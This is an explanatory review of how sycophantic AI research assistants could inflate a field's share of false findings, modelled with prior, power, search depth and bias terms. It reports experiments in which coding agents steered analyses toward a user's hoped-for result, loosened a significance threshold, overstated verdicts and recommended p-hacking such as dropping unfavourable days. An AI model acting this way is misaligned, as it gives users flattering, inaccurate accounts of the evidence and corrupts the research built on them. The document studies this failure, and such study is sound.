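# How sycophantic AI research assistants could change a field's rate of false findings

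## What is being estimated

Sycophancy in AI models is the tendency to favour what the user believes or wants over what the evidence supports. Researchers in many fields now use AI assistants to write analysis code, fit statistical models and draft results. A sycophantic assistant can make a study more likely to report an effect that does not exist. Across many studies, such errors could change the share of a field's published findings that are false. Nobody has measured that change directly, so estimates of it come from models of error, incentives and publication that use measurements of how assistants behave.

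*The Agentic Garden of Forking Paths* (Miao, Pritchard and Zou, 2026) illustrates the problem within a single study. It describes an experiment in which coding agents, which carry out a whole analysis on their own, used a large international survey to test whether immigration affects public support for welfare. Some agents also received a short paragraph stating a pro-immigration belief. One of these began with a simple regression that pooled all the countries, and found small, mostly negative effects that were not statistically significant. In its log, the agent attributed these results to differences between countries that had nothing to do with immigration, and proposed a fixed-effects model, which looks at changes within each country. That is a reasonable choice, but an agent with the opposite belief got an essentially identical negative estimate and took it as evidence that immigration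 erodes support for welfare.

The agent's belief came from a role the experimenters wrote, so the case only stands in for a researcher with a favourite hypothesis. Still, neither agent was told to reach a particular result, and each step was easy to defend. A separate AI reviewer checked 160 final analyses from the experiment for major errors and passed 137. Human reviewers with doctoral-level statistical training looked at 40 of them, and a majority passed 31.

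The agents had analysis flexibility, the freedom to choose among defensible ways of handling the same data, which social scientists also call researcher degrees of freedom. Analysts can choose whom to include, what to control for and how to measure the outcome. P-hacking means trying several analyses and reporting the one that gives a significant result. Flexibility can also do damage without p-hacking. *Intelligence Without Integrity* (Allen and Peterson, 2026) describes what Andrew Gelman and Eric Loken named the garden of forking paths, where the analyst doesn't intend to shape the outcome but makes choices that would have been different if the data had looked different.

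Sycophancy in data analysis looks rather different from the kind most studies measure. In *What Counts as AI Sycophancy?*, Ye, Ibrahim and colleagues (2026) reviewed 70 papers and found that 44 covered the blunt form, where a model drops a correct answer to agree with a user's mistake. Only 16 covered selective evidence, framing or omission that favours the user's leaning on a contestable question, which is much closer to what happened to the immigration data. Allen and Peterson coined "goal-conditioned analytical sycophancy" for cases where the user states no belief but asks the assistant to "show" an effect instead of asking whether there is one. A model that shows one form of sycophancy may not show the others. Ye and colleagues point out that one benchmark ranks Google's Gemini as the most sycophantic model it tested and another ranks it as the least. A general sycophancy score is therefore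 a poor substitute for measuring how often an assistant skews an analysis to suit the user.

### False positives and false findings

The false-positive rate, written α, is the probability that a study of a non-existent effect reports one. Its usual nominal value is 0.05, which is guaranteed only if the researcher fixed the analysis before looking at the data. *Inference After Coding Agents* (Gunsilius, Van Dijcke and Wüthrich, 2026) gives an example of how the guarantee fails otherwise. An agent studying the effect of a minimum wage on employment can look at teenagers or at adults, and either test would be valid if the researcher had specified it in advance. If the agent looks at both groups and reports the one with the larger response, the 5% rate no longer holds, even though the code is correct and the write-up describes the chosen test accurately. As an illustration, suppose the two tests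 are independent, neither group has a real effect, and the agent reports whichever test comes out significant. The chance of a false positive is then 9.75%.

How doubling α affects a field depends on two more quantities: the prior (π), which is the share of tested hypotheses that are true, and power, which is the probability that a study of a real effect detects it. For illustration, suppose a field tests 1,000 hypotheses once each, 100 of them are true, power is 0.35, α is 0.05, and nobody searches or selects. A null result is one that shows no significant effect.

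| | Positive result | Null result | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Effect exists | 35 | 65 | 100 |
| No effect | 45 | 855 | 900 |
| Total | 80 | 920 | 1,000 |

Of the 80 positive findings, 45 are false, or 56%, even though every test used a 5% significance level (α). The two percentages have different denominators. α is 45 out of the 900 hypotheses where there is no real effect, while the share of false findings is 45 out of the 80 positive findings. Statisticians also call this share the false discovery rate, and one minus it the positive predictive value.

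At the same α, the share of findings that are false can vary widely with how many hypotheses are true. If 500 of the 1,000 hypotheses were true, the same tests would give 175 true positives and 25 false ones, so only 12.5% of findings would be false. With 100 true hypotheses, raising α to 0.10 while holding power constant would double the false positives to 90 and raise the false share from 56% to 72%. Holding power constant is a simplification, since a search that turns up spurious effects will also turn up some real ones that a single test would have missed.

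*Phantom Evidence* (Kamitani and Shirakawa, 2026) expresses this relation in odds. The odds that a claim is true after a convincing result equal the odds beforehand times a ratio, which is the chance of such a result if the claim is true divided by the chance if it is false. In the count above, the odds start at 1 to 9 and the ratio is 0.35 over 0.05, or 7, so the odds end at 7 to 9, the same as 35 to 45. The paper argues that generative AI does its damage by raising the ratio's denominator, because it makes convincing results easy to produce even when the claim is false.

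Readers mostly see the 80 positive results, not the 920 null results that would put them in proportion. *It must be very hard to publish null results* (Briggs, Mellon and Arel-Bundock, 2026) examined about 100,000 political science articles from 2010 to 2024 and found that fewer than 2% of those that used statistics reported only null findings in the abstract.

### Why assistants lean towards the user

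The usual explanation for sycophancy is preference training. People compare pairs of answers, a second model learns to predict which answer they would pick, and developers then train the assistant to give answers that the second model scores highly. If people like agreement, this training rewards it. People do seem to like it. In two experiments with 1,604 participants, *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025) found that people who read sycophantic answers about personal conflicts rated them about 9% higher in quality and trusted the model more.

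Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026) showed in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* that, under light training pressure, sycophancy grows if answers that endorse a user's false belief earn a higher reward on average than answers that correct it. The shift is small if the model would almost always have corrected the user before training, and can be larger if the model was undecided. A model seems likely to be undecided when an analysis has several defensible options, though their experiments did not cover data analysis.

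However, preference training may not be the main source of sycophancy. In *Don't Blame The Preferences*, Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026) tested three small open models after every stage of training on three sycophancy benchmarks. Before preference training, the models already had at least 92% of the sycophancy score they had after it. The preference stage raised the score in only four of nine comparisons, by 4.2 percentage points on average. The two accounts could be reconciled by separating two behaviours, as Yao, Parihar and colleagues (2026) do in *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models*. Deference to a claim in the prompt was already present in every base model they tested, before any training as an assistant. Dropping an answer once the user objects was largely absent from base models and appeared in every later version.

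Both would matter in research. A scientist who states the hypothesis in the opening message invites the first behaviour, and one who answers a null result with "are you sure?" invites the second. (Yao and colleagues used multiple-choice questions, so the step to data analysis is an inference.)

Companies may also have a commercial reason to make assistants sycophantic, even without a reward for agreement. *AI Sycophancy from Surprise-Based Verification* (Cheng and Reshidi, 2026) presents a formal model in which a company wants its assistant to look reliable, and users check surprising answers more often than expected ones. If the difference in checking is large enough, the company does best by shading some answers towards what users already believe. Researchers who double-check only the results they dislike would create this incentive.

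### Where confirmation can enter a study

An assistant can favour confirmation before any data come in, through its choice of hypotheses. In *Thousands of scientists find AI rarely says no in science*, Bao, Wu and colleagues (2026) had 26 language models propose hypotheses for research puzzles taken from recent preprints. Human authors predicted no effect in only 0.8% of papers, and every model did so even less often. In 90.6% of the cases where the human authors predicted no effect, none of the models did. When used as judges, the models rated nearly every idea in the upper middle of the scale, while experts gave weak ideas much lower scores.

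If researchers relied on such judges, more weak hypotheses would be tested and the prior would fall. But scientists in the same survey were more willing to pursue ideas they thought likely to be true, which would push the prior up. Sycophancy also may not explain all of the models' behavior. Base models did not consistently propose more null hypotheses than their assistant versions, and the models may have learned to propose so few from a published literature short of null results.

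A similar bias affects the choice of test. In a classic psychology puzzle, the player sees the numbers 2, 4, 6 and has to find the rule behind them. *Failing to Falsify* (2026) reports that eleven language models often proposed new triples that fitted their current guess instead of ones that might break it. In *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI*, Batista and Griffiths (2026) gave 557 people a version in which a chatbot supplied the examples and the rule was "all even numbers". With the chatbot's default behaviour, 5.9% of people found the rule, compared with 29.5% when the examples were random sequences of even numbers. They also show mathematically that even a perfectly rational user who does not know that the assistant picked the examples to suit the user's hypothesis will grow more certain of it without, on average, getting closer to the truth.

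After the data are collected, the assistant can influence which analyses a researcher tries and which one the paper reports. Miao and colleagues could observe this because each of their agents fitted 100 models over ten rounds and logged all of them. In the first round, agents with opposing beliefs got nearly identical results. The gap widened as they used earlier results to decide what to try next, and it widened again when each agent picked one model to report. A run took about 15 minutes and cost $1.68, so this kind of search no longer requires most of the labour that once limited it. This is the route that raises the false-positive rate. On simulated data with no effects, the four agents that Gunsilius and colleagues asked for a compelling finding reported a significant one between 54% and 98% of the time.

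The last opening is the verdict, the sentence that states what the numbers mean. Alizadeh, Gilardi and colleagues (2026), in *AI Coding Agents in Social Science*, ran two agents on the same immigration question. Under a neutral prompt, Claude Code concluded in 2 of 20 runs that the data supported the hypothesis. Under a prompt to select the results that best matched the hypothesis, it did so in 18 of 20, though its estimates hardly changed. It did this mostly by leaving out any rule for what would count as support. The other agent, Codex, increased its supportive verdicts only from 3 runs to 5. People's verdicts also depend on more than their test results. Among 73 human teams who had analysed the question earlier, the share of supportive test results explained only about a third of the variation in what the teams concluded. For someone who reads only the abstract, an overstated verdict is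 as much a false positive as a p-hacked one, but checking only the estimates will miss it.

### Why the field-wide effect needs a model

Measuring the effect directly would require knowing which of a field's findings are false, which were produced with an assistant, and what the same researchers would have reported without it. Experimenters can simulate a dataset with a known correct answer and check whether an agent's conclusions match it, but such tests cover only a few agents and tasks, and they leave out journals and rival laboratories.

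Trends in the literature do not settle the matter either. Bao and colleagues examined nearly 39 million papers in medicine and social science from 2010 to 2025. The share of abstracts without a null statement had been falling, but it rose in both fields after the release of ChatGPT in November 2022. This rise need not mean more false findings, because a null statement in an abstract can be a prediction, a result or a convention, and a move towards questions with large datasets and high power would produce the same trend. Bao and colleagues also simulated a field under heavy AI use, but they present the simulation as a conceptual illustration, not as evidence.

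A model has to build the field-wide figure from parts that someone can measure or at least bound:

| Quantity | Meaning | How an assistant could change it |
|---|---|---|
| Prior (π) | Share of tested hypotheses that are true | By proposing or approving weak hypotheses |
| Power | Probability that a study of a real effect detects it | By searching, which also finds some real effects |
| False-positive rate (α) | Probability that a study of a non-existent effect reports one | By searching, selecting or overstating |
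| AI use (a) | Share of the field's studies analysed with an assistant | Set by researchers' adoption |
| Steering rate (s) | Share of AI-assisted studies in which the assistant searches for, or selects, the result the user favours | Depends on the model and the prompt |
| Search depth (m) | Number of independent tests to which the search is equivalent | By trying more, and more varied, analyses |

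Search depth, m, is the equivalent number of independent tests an agent runs. An agent that fits 100 models to one dataset has an m below 100, perhaps far below, because the models share most of their data and many of their choices. Multiplying AI use by the steering rate gives the share of a field's studies that are steered. If researchers use an assistant in half of the studies and it steers a fifth of those, it steers one study in ten, and the error rate in the rest is unchanged.

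## Calculating the share of false findings

Three of these quantities, the prior, the false-positive rate and power, determine what share of a field's positive findings are false. Statisticians write power as 1−β, where β is the probability that a study misses a real effect. Of all the hypotheses a field tests, a fraction π are true, and studies detect a fraction 1−β of those, so true positives make up π(1−β) of all studies. A fraction 1−π are false, and a fraction α of those give a positive result anyway, so false positives make up α(1−π). Dividing the true positives by all the positives gives the positive predictive value:

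PPV = π(1−β) / [π(1−β) + α(1−π)]

The share of false findings is one minus this value. For the earlier count of 1,000 hypotheses (π = 0.10, power of 0.35 and α = 0.05), it is 56%.

*Why Most Published Research Findings Are False* (Ioannidis, 2005) made the formula widely known. It uses R, the ratio of true to false hypotheses tested, instead of π. A positive finding is more likely true than false only if power times R is greater than α. In the example, R is 1/9 and power times R is 0.039, which is below α, so most positive findings would be false even if every analyst were flawless. The formula treats each hypothesis as either true or false and doesn't separately account for effects that are real but tiny. *Are most published research findings false in a continuous universe?* (2022) recounts critics' objections to this simplification.

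### Bias as a fixed fraction

Ioannidis then added a bias term, u, which is the proportion of analyses that would not have produced a finding but that researchers report as findings anyway. The term covers choices in design, data handling, analysis and presentation, but not errors due to chance alone.

In the model, bias turns a fraction u of would-be null results into positive ones. False hypotheses would give null results at a rate of 1−α, so their false-positive rate rises to α + u(1−α). Power rises as well, to (1−β) + uβ, because bias also rescues some real effects that the test missed. (The original table lacked a pair of parentheses in its entry for false positives, which Ioannidis (2022) supplied in *Correction*.)

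For example, u = 0.10 in the same field raises the false-positive rate to 14.5%, power to 41.5%, and the share of false findings from 56% to 76%. Ioannidis's own example has a far lower prior. Researchers test 100,000 gene variants for a link to schizophrenia, about ten of the links are real, and power is 60%. Without bias, a statistically significant link has a 12 in 10,000 chance of being real. With u = 0.10, the chance falls to 4.4 in 10,000.

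Ioannidis assumed that u is the same for true and false hypotheses, since researchers usually can't know which are which. This seems a fair starting point for a sycophantic assistant, which responds to the user's hopes and doesn't know the truth either. But a near miss may be easier to overstate than a clear null result, and real effects produce more near misses. Bias can also hide real effects, which Ioannidis called reverse bias. For example, an assistant may help a user who hopes a drug has no side effects to hide evidence of one.

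Better data can't remove this kind of bias. In a reply to Goodman and Greenland (2007), Ioannidis (2007) noted that as α and β both shrink towards zero, the predictive value approaches R/(R+u), which is 53% in the example, and not 1. Goodman and Greenland had argued in *Why Most Published Research Findings Are False: Problems in the Analysis* that the original proof was partly circular, because its model severely reduces how much evidence any study can provide. With u = 0.10, no result, however strong, can multiply the odds that a hypothesis is true by more than ten.

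That objection is strongest when u is a guess. For AI agents, experimenters can estimate u by running the same agent on the same data with and without a stated preference and counting how many null reports become positive.

### Search as repeated tests

P-hacking needs a different model because it succeeds only if some analysis passes the test. Suppose the search is equivalent to m independent tests. If there is no effect, each test comes out null with probability 1−α, so all m do with probability (1−α)^m. The chance of at least one significant result is then 1−(1−α)^m, which replaces α in the formula. By the same reasoning, power becomes 1−β^m. Ioannidis used this algebra for a different situation, in which several teams study one question with separate data and at least one gets a positive result.

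The table illustrates this calculation with power of 0.35 and α = 0.05 for each test. It assumes that researchers search to the same depth in every study in the field and report a positive result if they find one.

| Search depth (m) | False-positive rate | Power | False share if π = 0.10 | False share if π = 0.50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 35% | 56% | 12.5% |
| 5 | 23% | 88% | 70% | 20% |
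| 20 | 64% | nearly 100% | 85% | 39% |
| Unlimited | 100% | 100% | 90% | 50% |

Going from one test to 20 multiplies the false-positive rate by almost 13, but the false share rises only from 56% to 85%, in large part because power also rises. Out of 1,000 hypotheses, 100 of them true, the field now reports nearly all of the real effects instead of 35, and 577 false findings instead of 45. The field would look very productive from the outside, with 677 positive findings instead of 80.

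In this calculation, the prior (the share of hypotheses that are true) matters even more than the number of tests per study. In a field where half the hypotheses are true, 39% of findings are false after 20 tests per study, compared with 56% after just one test per study in a field where a tenth are true. In *Questionable research practices may have little effect on replicability*, Ulrich and Miller (2020) similarly concluded that the base rate of true effects is the main influence on how often results replicate, even when the model includes questionable practices.

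Some studies may search while others don't, in which case the overall false-positive rate is a weighted average of the two groups' rates. Gunsilius and colleagues tested a statistical correction on a simple artificial selector that reports the smallest of six independent p-values 80% of the time and a random one otherwise. Its false-positive rate is 0.8 × 26.5% + 0.2 × 5%, or about 22%. AI-assisted studies with a steering rate of 80% and a search depth of six would have the same rate.

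### The best and worst cases

*The Certainty Bound* (Pollanen, 2026) uses one ratio, power divided by α, to determine how reliable or unreliable a significant result can be. This ratio, which the paper calls leverage, is the one that multiplied the odds in the earlier example. A significant result therefore adds the log of the leverage to the log-odds that the hypothesis is true. Readers who know only that the result was significant can learn no more from it than that.

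Power can't exceed 1, so at α = 0.05 leverage can't exceed 20. This puts a ceiling on the predictive value:

PPV ≤ π / [π + α(1−π)]

The ceiling is 95% if half the tested hypotheses are true, 69% if a tenth are, and 17% if one in a hundred is. With π = 0.10, at least 31% of positive findings are false, no matter how large the samples or how honest the researchers. Leverage would have to be 171 for 95% of positive findings to be true at that prior. The ceiling applies to a single yes-or-no test of significance. An exact estimate or a series of independent replications can provide more information.

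In the worst case, researchers never publish a null result and can always try another analysis. Both the false-positive rate and power then approach 1. Leverage also approaches 1, so the predictive value falls to the prior, which Pollanen calls collapse. In the example, every study would report a positive finding and 90% of the findings would be false, so a reported finding would be no more likely to be true than a hypothesis picked at random from those the field had tested.

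Pollanen thinks most real fields stop short of this, because researchers sometimes accept a null result. In the full version of the model, they publish the null result after each failed test with probability q, and otherwise try another analysis. The false-positive rate is then

α × (1 − s^m) / (1 − s), where s = (1−α)(1−q)

and power has the same form, with 1−β in place of α and β in place of 1−α. When q is above zero, the damage levels off as m grows. As an illustration, with π = 0.10, power of 0.35 and q = 0.2, an unlimited search leads to a false share of 72%. With q = 0.5 it is 62%.

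An AI agent's willingness to accept a null result can matter more than its budget for running tests. An agent with an unlimited budget that accepts a null result one time in five produces a smaller share of false findings than an agent that can run only 20 tests but never accepts a null, for which the share is 85%. Cheap computing is most harmful when the assistant or its user refuses to accept a null result.

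### How much flexibility is worth

Simulations give some idea of the size of m in the formula. In *False-Positive Psychology*, Simmons, Nelson and Simonsohn (2011) generated 15,000 random samples for each of several common practices, using two groups of 20 people with no real difference between them. They counted how often at least one analysis was significant at the 5% level. The last column below converts each rate into the number of independent tests that would produce it. The number of analyses for the combinations assumes that every option is crossed with every other. Both calculations are illustrative.

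| Practice | Analyses | False-positive rate | Equivalent m |
|---|---|---|---|
| Testing two correlated outcomes and their average | 3 | 9.5% | 1.9 |
| Adding 10 people per group if the first test fails | 2 | 7.7% | 1.6 |
| Controlling for gender, or letting the effect vary with it | 3 | 11.7% | 2.4 |
| Choosing which of three conditions to compare | 4 | 12.6% | 2.6 |
| Outcomes and added people | 6 | 14.4% | 3.0 |
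| Outcomes, added people and gender | 18 | 30.9% | 7.2 |
| All four | 72 | 60.7% | 18.2 |

None of the four practices looks serious alone, but together they make a false positive more likely than not. The equivalent depths roughly multiply, as the product of the four separate values is about 19, close to the 18 for the combination. An assistant that slightly favours the user at each of several choices could therefore do much more harm than a check on any one choice would suggest.

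Simmons and colleagues also showed how easily this happens in a real experiment with 20 undergraduates. They used such freedoms to get a statistically significant result that hearing a Beatles song about old age, instead of a control song, lowered people's actual age by 1.4 years.

Stefan and Schönbrodt (2023), in *Big little lies*, simulated 12 p-hacking strategies, again on data with no effect. The results varied widely:

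- Choosing among ten uncorrelated outcomes gave a false-positive rate of about 40%, as the formula predicts for m = 10. The rate was lower when the outcomes were correlated.
- Trying 12 ways of excluding outliers, each with at least three tests, gave almost 30%, which is equivalent to about seven independent tests.
- Switching among seven versions of a test for a difference between two groups gave about 7.5%, or one and a half independent tests.

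In general, the rate rose with the number of tests and with how much the data changed between them. Larger samples rarely lowered it. When Stefan and Schönbrodt applied several strategies one after another, each raised the rate less than it would have alone. Excluding outliers raised it by 10 percentage points when used alone, but by 3.5 points at the end of a sequence. This differs from the multiplying pattern above, probably because a sequence leaves most combinations of choices untried.

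For these figures, Stefan and Schönbrodt assumed that researchers would not automate their p-hacking and would know only a few methods for each step. They left out most combinations of control variables because trying them all would take a script. Coding agents routinely write such scripts, so the figures may be too low for AI-assisted research. Stefan and Schönbrodt also point out that the false-positive rate depends on how many tests a researcher would have been willing to run, even if the first one succeeds. So m may be greater than 1 even when the log contains only one analysis.

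### When the tests overlap

*Recursively Self-Improving LLM Agents with Causality-Driven Exploration* (He, Wu and colleagues, 2026) measured how much language models raise the false-positive rate by analysing the same data repeatedly. The researchers built experiments from real databases, such as Amazon's records of book purchases and reviews, and randomly assigned a treatment that had no effect. Eleven models each analysed 240 experiments. A model had ten rounds to revise which background variables it adjusted for, and saw the estimate and p-value each time. It then told a product team whether the effect was significant.

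Ten independent tests, each with a 5% false-positive rate, would give at least one false positive 40% of the time. After ten rounds of searching, the models' false-positive rate was 11.1%, compared with 7.5% for the first analysis, which they chose before seeing any results. If each test had a 7.5% rate, about one and a half independent tests would give the same 11.1%.

The models' restraint doesn't explain the low figure. He and colleagues also took analyses that the models had proposed under a safer procedure, reran them on the full data and reported the most significant one. The rate was still only 8.8% to 12.1%, depending on the model. All the analyses used the same people or products, outcome and random assignment, so an apparent effect produced by chance in one analysis usually appeared in the others too.

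The agents tested by Gunsilius and colleagues had far more freedom. Their simulated data described a fictional employment programme with nine outcomes at two dates, and the agents could also choose subgroups and regression models. Their lowest false-positive rate, 54%, is equivalent to about 15 independent tests, and their highest, 98%, to about 76. The requests also differed, since these agents had to produce a compelling finding, while He and colleagues' product team asked a neutral question. Even so, the contrast suggests that which choices an agent can vary matters more than how many models it fits. It is best to set m from the false-positive rate on data with no effect rather than from a count of analyses.

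Even then, power may rise much less than 1−β^m implies. Stefan and Schönbrodt simulated only data without effects, so their rates can't show how much power rises, but there are two reasons to expect a smaller increase than the formula gives.

One source of error is the overlap between tests. Suppose two tests each have power of 0.35, and their test statistics are normally distributed with a correlation of 0.5. Reporting whichever is significant gives a false-positive rate of 9.1%, equivalent to running 1.86 independent tests. For that number of tests, the formula predicts power of 55%, but the true figure is 50%. Correlated tests share rare false positives less often than they share the more common true positives, so searching helps false hypotheses more than the formula predicts.

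The other reason is that the extra analyses are often worse at finding the real effect. A subgroup with half the participants has power of about 20%, compared with 35% for the full sample, but its false-positive rate is still 5%. A treatment that works may also have no effect on most of the outcomes an agent tries. If an agent runs five independent tests and only one of them can detect the real effect, the false-positive rate is 23%, as before, but power is 47% instead of 88%. At π = 0.10, the share of false findings is then 81% instead of 70%. If power didn't rise at all, it would be 85%. One of Pollanen's worked examples also holds power constant, at 0.80, while searching raises α from 0.05 to 0.20, and the share of false findings rises from 36% to 69%.

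### When bias fits better than search

The bias term can reproduce the false-positive rate of any search. For example, a search of depth five and a bias of u = 0.185 both give a rate of 23%. That bias also gives the same power, 47%, as a search in which four of the five tests cannot detect the real effect. If a field adopts a stricter threshold of α = 0.005, five independent tests give a false positive only 2.5% of the time, but the same bias still gives one 19% of the time.

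The bias term therefore suits sycophancy that doesn't depend on passing a test, most clearly an overstated verdict. *Do AI Coding Agents Homogenize Research?* (2026) reports further results from the immigration experiment with Claude Code and Codex. When Claude Code was told to favour the hypothesis, the share of its estimates that were significantly negative, and so supported the hypothesis, rose only from 18.7% to 26.0%. In one run, the agent loosened its threshold to count a p-value of 0.10 as support.

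A search model fitted to those estimates would not account for most of the change in the agent's verdicts, which went from 2 supportive runs in 20 to 18. As a rough illustration, if the neutral runs show how often the agent would have reported support anyway, 16 of the other 18 verdicts changed, so u is about 0.89. For Codex, whose supportive verdicts rose from 3 to 5, u is about 0.12. Both figures come from an explicit instruction and only 20 runs per prompt, so they can't be used to estimate what happens when a user merely hopes for a result.

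Other behaviour is harder to classify. *Learnings and Pitfalls from AI-Assisted A/B Experimentation at Scale* (2026) describes agents helping with A/B tests, which compare two versions of a product on randomly assigned users. In some sessions, the agent recommended p-hacking techniques such as removing readings from unfavourable days. Removing one day and testing again is a search, but it adds little to m because most of the data stay the same. Removing unfavourable days until the result is positive is closer to u, because almost any dataset would then yield a finding.

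A study can also involve both, if an assistant searches first and then overstates any null result that remains. The false-positive rate is then 1−(1−u)(1−α)^m, and power is 1−(1−u)β^m. For example, with π = 0.10, u = 0.10 and m = 5, the share of false findings is 75%, slightly less than the 76% from bias alone. The share is lower only because the formula assumes that all five tests can detect a real effect, which raises power from 42% to 90%. If only one of the five can detect it, power is 52% and the false share is 84%.

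## Choosing starting values for a field

To apply the formula to a field, we need the field's prior and power before assistants arrive. To go from one study to the whole field, we also need AI use, the share of studies that researchers analyse with an assistant. Nobody can observe the prior directly, because that would require knowing which hypotheses are true, so researchers estimate it from the results other people get when they repeat published studies.

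### What repeated studies measure

In a reproduction, researchers rerun the original analysis on the original data. In a robustness check, they try other reasonable analyses of the same data, and in a replication they test the same question with new data.

In 2015, the Open Science Collaboration, a large group of researchers, drew wide attention to replication by repeating psychology experiments. *A Statistical Case for Qualified Scientific Optimism* (van Zwet, Gelman and Więcek, 2026) includes 97 of these replications, of which 35% had statistically significant results.

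*Investigating the replicability of the social and behavioural sciences* (Tyner, Abatayo and colleagues, 2026), part of a broader project called SCORE, reports replications of 274 positive claims from 164 papers published in 54 journals between 2009 and 2018. Counting each paper once, 49% replicated, with a new result that was significant and showed the original pattern. Another 40% gave a null result, and 10% gave a significant result with a different pattern. The replication rate ranged from 42.5% in economics to 63.1% in education, but these disciplines had only 24 and 13 papers, so the difference could easily be due to chance. These data give no good reason to assign economics a lower prior than education.

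The replication rate also depends on what counts as success. Tyner and colleagues applied 13 measures and got rates from 28.6% to 74.8%. The highest rate came from pooling each replication with the original study, which counts the original result as evidence that it replicated.

Published findings hold up much better in reanalyses of old data than in replications. Brodeur, Mikola and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducibility and robustness of economics and political science research*, examined 110 articles from leading journals that require authors to share data and code. They reproduced more than 85% of the published claims. In their robustness checks, 72% of significant estimates stayed significant and kept their direction, and the median reanalysed effect was 99% of the published one. In Tyner and colleagues' replications, by contrast, the median effect fell from a correlation of 0.25 to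 0.10.

The two projects sampled different papers, but much of the difference between their results probably comes from the data. A reanalysis reuses the original sample, including any luck that made the effect look large. The 72% is therefore better treated as evidence of how often a conclusion depends on the analyst's choices than as an estimate of how many findings are true. SCORE gives a similar figure. *Large-Scale Collaboration Releases New Findings on Research Credibility* (Center for Open Science, 2026) reports that at least five independent analysts reanalysed each of 100 papers, and that 74% of their analyses led to the original conclusion, 24% to no effect or an unclear result, and 2% to the opposite effect. If reasonable choices can turn a positive result into a null one this often, an assistant may be able to use the same choices to turn a null result into a positive one.

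### Why a replication rate is not the share of true findings

A field with no false findings can still have a low replication rate. If every hypothesis is true and every study has power of 0.35, all the significant results are correct, but exact repeats of those studies succeed only 35% of the time. Conversely, Tyner and colleagues point out that an original study and its replication can share a confounder or a faulty measure, and so agree on a wrong interpretation.

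In the true-or-false model, true findings replicate at a rate equal to the power of the replication, w. False findings replicate with probability α/2, because the new result has to be significant and also point the same way as the old one. The replication rate r is therefore

r = PPV × w + (1 − PPV) × α/2

and solving for the predictive value gives

PPV = (r − α/2) / (w − α/2)

The odds that a tested hypothesis was true equal the odds that a finding is true multiplied by the original studies' α/power. The table shows this calculation for a replication rate of 49.3%, assuming the original studies had power of 0.35 and the replications used α = 0.05.

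| Power of the replications | Share of findings that are true | Prior if original α was 0.05 | Prior if original α was 0.15 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 48% | 0.12 | 0.29 |
| 0.75 | 65% | 0.21 | 0.44 |
| 0.60 | 81% | 0.38 | 0.65 |
| 0.50 | 99% | 0.91 | 0.97 |

A field where an eighth of the hypotheses are true can therefore have the same replication rate as one where nearly all of them are true.

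The true power for real effects probably lies somewhere between 0.65 and 0.99, though it will vary a lot from claim to claim. Tyner and colleagues' replications had median power of 99.6%, which would suggest using the top row, but that is the power to detect an effect as large as the published one, and published effects tend to be too large. A replication with the median sample of 545 would detect a simple correlation of 0.10, the median replication effect, only about 65% of the time. The typical real effect is probably larger than 0.10, because the median also includes claims with no real effect.

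The last column allows for researchers who already used flexibility in their analyses before AI assistants existed. Replications can fail because of p-hacking or a poor choice of hypotheses in the original studies, and the replication rate alone isn't enough to separate these causes. A higher α in the original studies means that more of the failures come from p-hacking and fewer from the choice of hypotheses, so the estimated prior goes up.

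Forecasts offer another way to estimate the prior. Traders bet on which studies will replicate, and researchers can convert the prices into a probability that each hypothesis was true before it was tested. In psychology, this method has given a median prior of 9%. People seem to have some skill at such forecasts. In SCORE, the two groups of human forecasters were right about 76% and 78% of the time, according to the Center for Open Science. Even if forecasters can pick out the weaker studies, the estimate of the prior may be poor, because the conversion again depends on assumptions about power and α.

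### Estimating power

Estimating a study's power from its own effect size and sample size can be badly misleading, because studies that overestimate an effect are more likely to reach significance, and significant results are more likely to be published. For example, the median original sample in Tyner and colleagues' data was 206. A study of that size has 95% power to detect a correlation of 0.25, the median published effect, but only 30% power to detect a correlation of 0.10, the median effect in the replications.

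Van Zwet and colleagues collected z-values (estimated effects divided by their standard errors) from about 180,000 studies in 16 datasets, rather than relying on any single study's effect size. A z-value is the true effect, measured in standard errors, plus random noise with a known spread. The z-values in a field vary more than noise alone would cause, and subtracting the noise leaves an estimate of how the true effects are distributed. The researchers used this distribution to calculate each field's average chance of a significant result, after correcting for unpublished null results.

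Average power, the chance that a study gets a significant result, ranged from 28% in Cochrane reviews of medical treatments to 52% based on p-values from medical abstracts and papers. Most researchers design their studies to reach 80% power, but only 12% to 33% of studies did.

These averages aren't quite power as the formula defines it, because they cover all studies, including any that tested effects that don't exist. In the true-or-false model, the average chance of significance is π(1−β) + α(1−π), the denominator of the formula for the predictive value. Each average therefore implies a minimum value for the prior, π. Even if every study of a real effect found a significant result, an average of 28% would require π to be at least 0.24 when α is 0.05, and an average of 52% would require at least 0.49. Both minimums are well above the 9% from prediction markets. They could be too high, though,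 because van Zwet and colleagues' correction deals with missing null results but not with p-hacking, which adds significant results that a single planned test wouldn't have given.

### Real effects that don't replicate

Van Zwet and colleagues reject the division of hypotheses into true and false, so they don't think a better value for π is the answer. They argue that few effects in medicine or social science are exactly zero, and that no finite dataset can distinguish zero from a very small effect. They also object that the model gives studies only two chances of significance, 5% if there is no effect and some much higher figure if there is one. Researchers could arrange that only if they knew the size of the effect before designing the study. In van Zwet and colleagues' data, the chance of significance varies continuously, and weak studies are more common than strong ones.

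They ask instead how often a result has the correct sign, meaning the effect goes in the direction the study reported. Across the 16 datasets, they estimate that a result that just reaches p = 0.05 has a 30% to 44% chance of succeeding in an exact replication, but an 85% to 97% chance of having the correct sign. Among all significant results, at least 96% have the correct sign in every dataset. A field can therefore have a low replication rate even when nearly all its significant findings have the correct sign.

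This calculation is a strong argument against reading a 49% replication rate as "half of it is false", but it is weaker as reassurance. Getting the sign right is an easier test than most readers have in mind, since a drug with a negligible benefit passes it and a random guess passes it half the time. The calculation also assumes that nobody selected the analysis for its result. Van Zwet and colleagues say their optimism doesn't extend to studies that there is reason to distrust, and they list researcher degrees of freedom among their concerns.

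A sycophantic assistant violates that assumption, and it can do harm even if no effect is exactly zero. Suppose the true effect is half a standard error in one direction, and the user hopes for an effect in the other direction. A single test gives a significant result in the hoped-for direction 0.7% of the time. An assistant that runs 20 independent tests and reports any such result finds one 13% of the time. That finding would be false by van Zwet and colleagues' standard.

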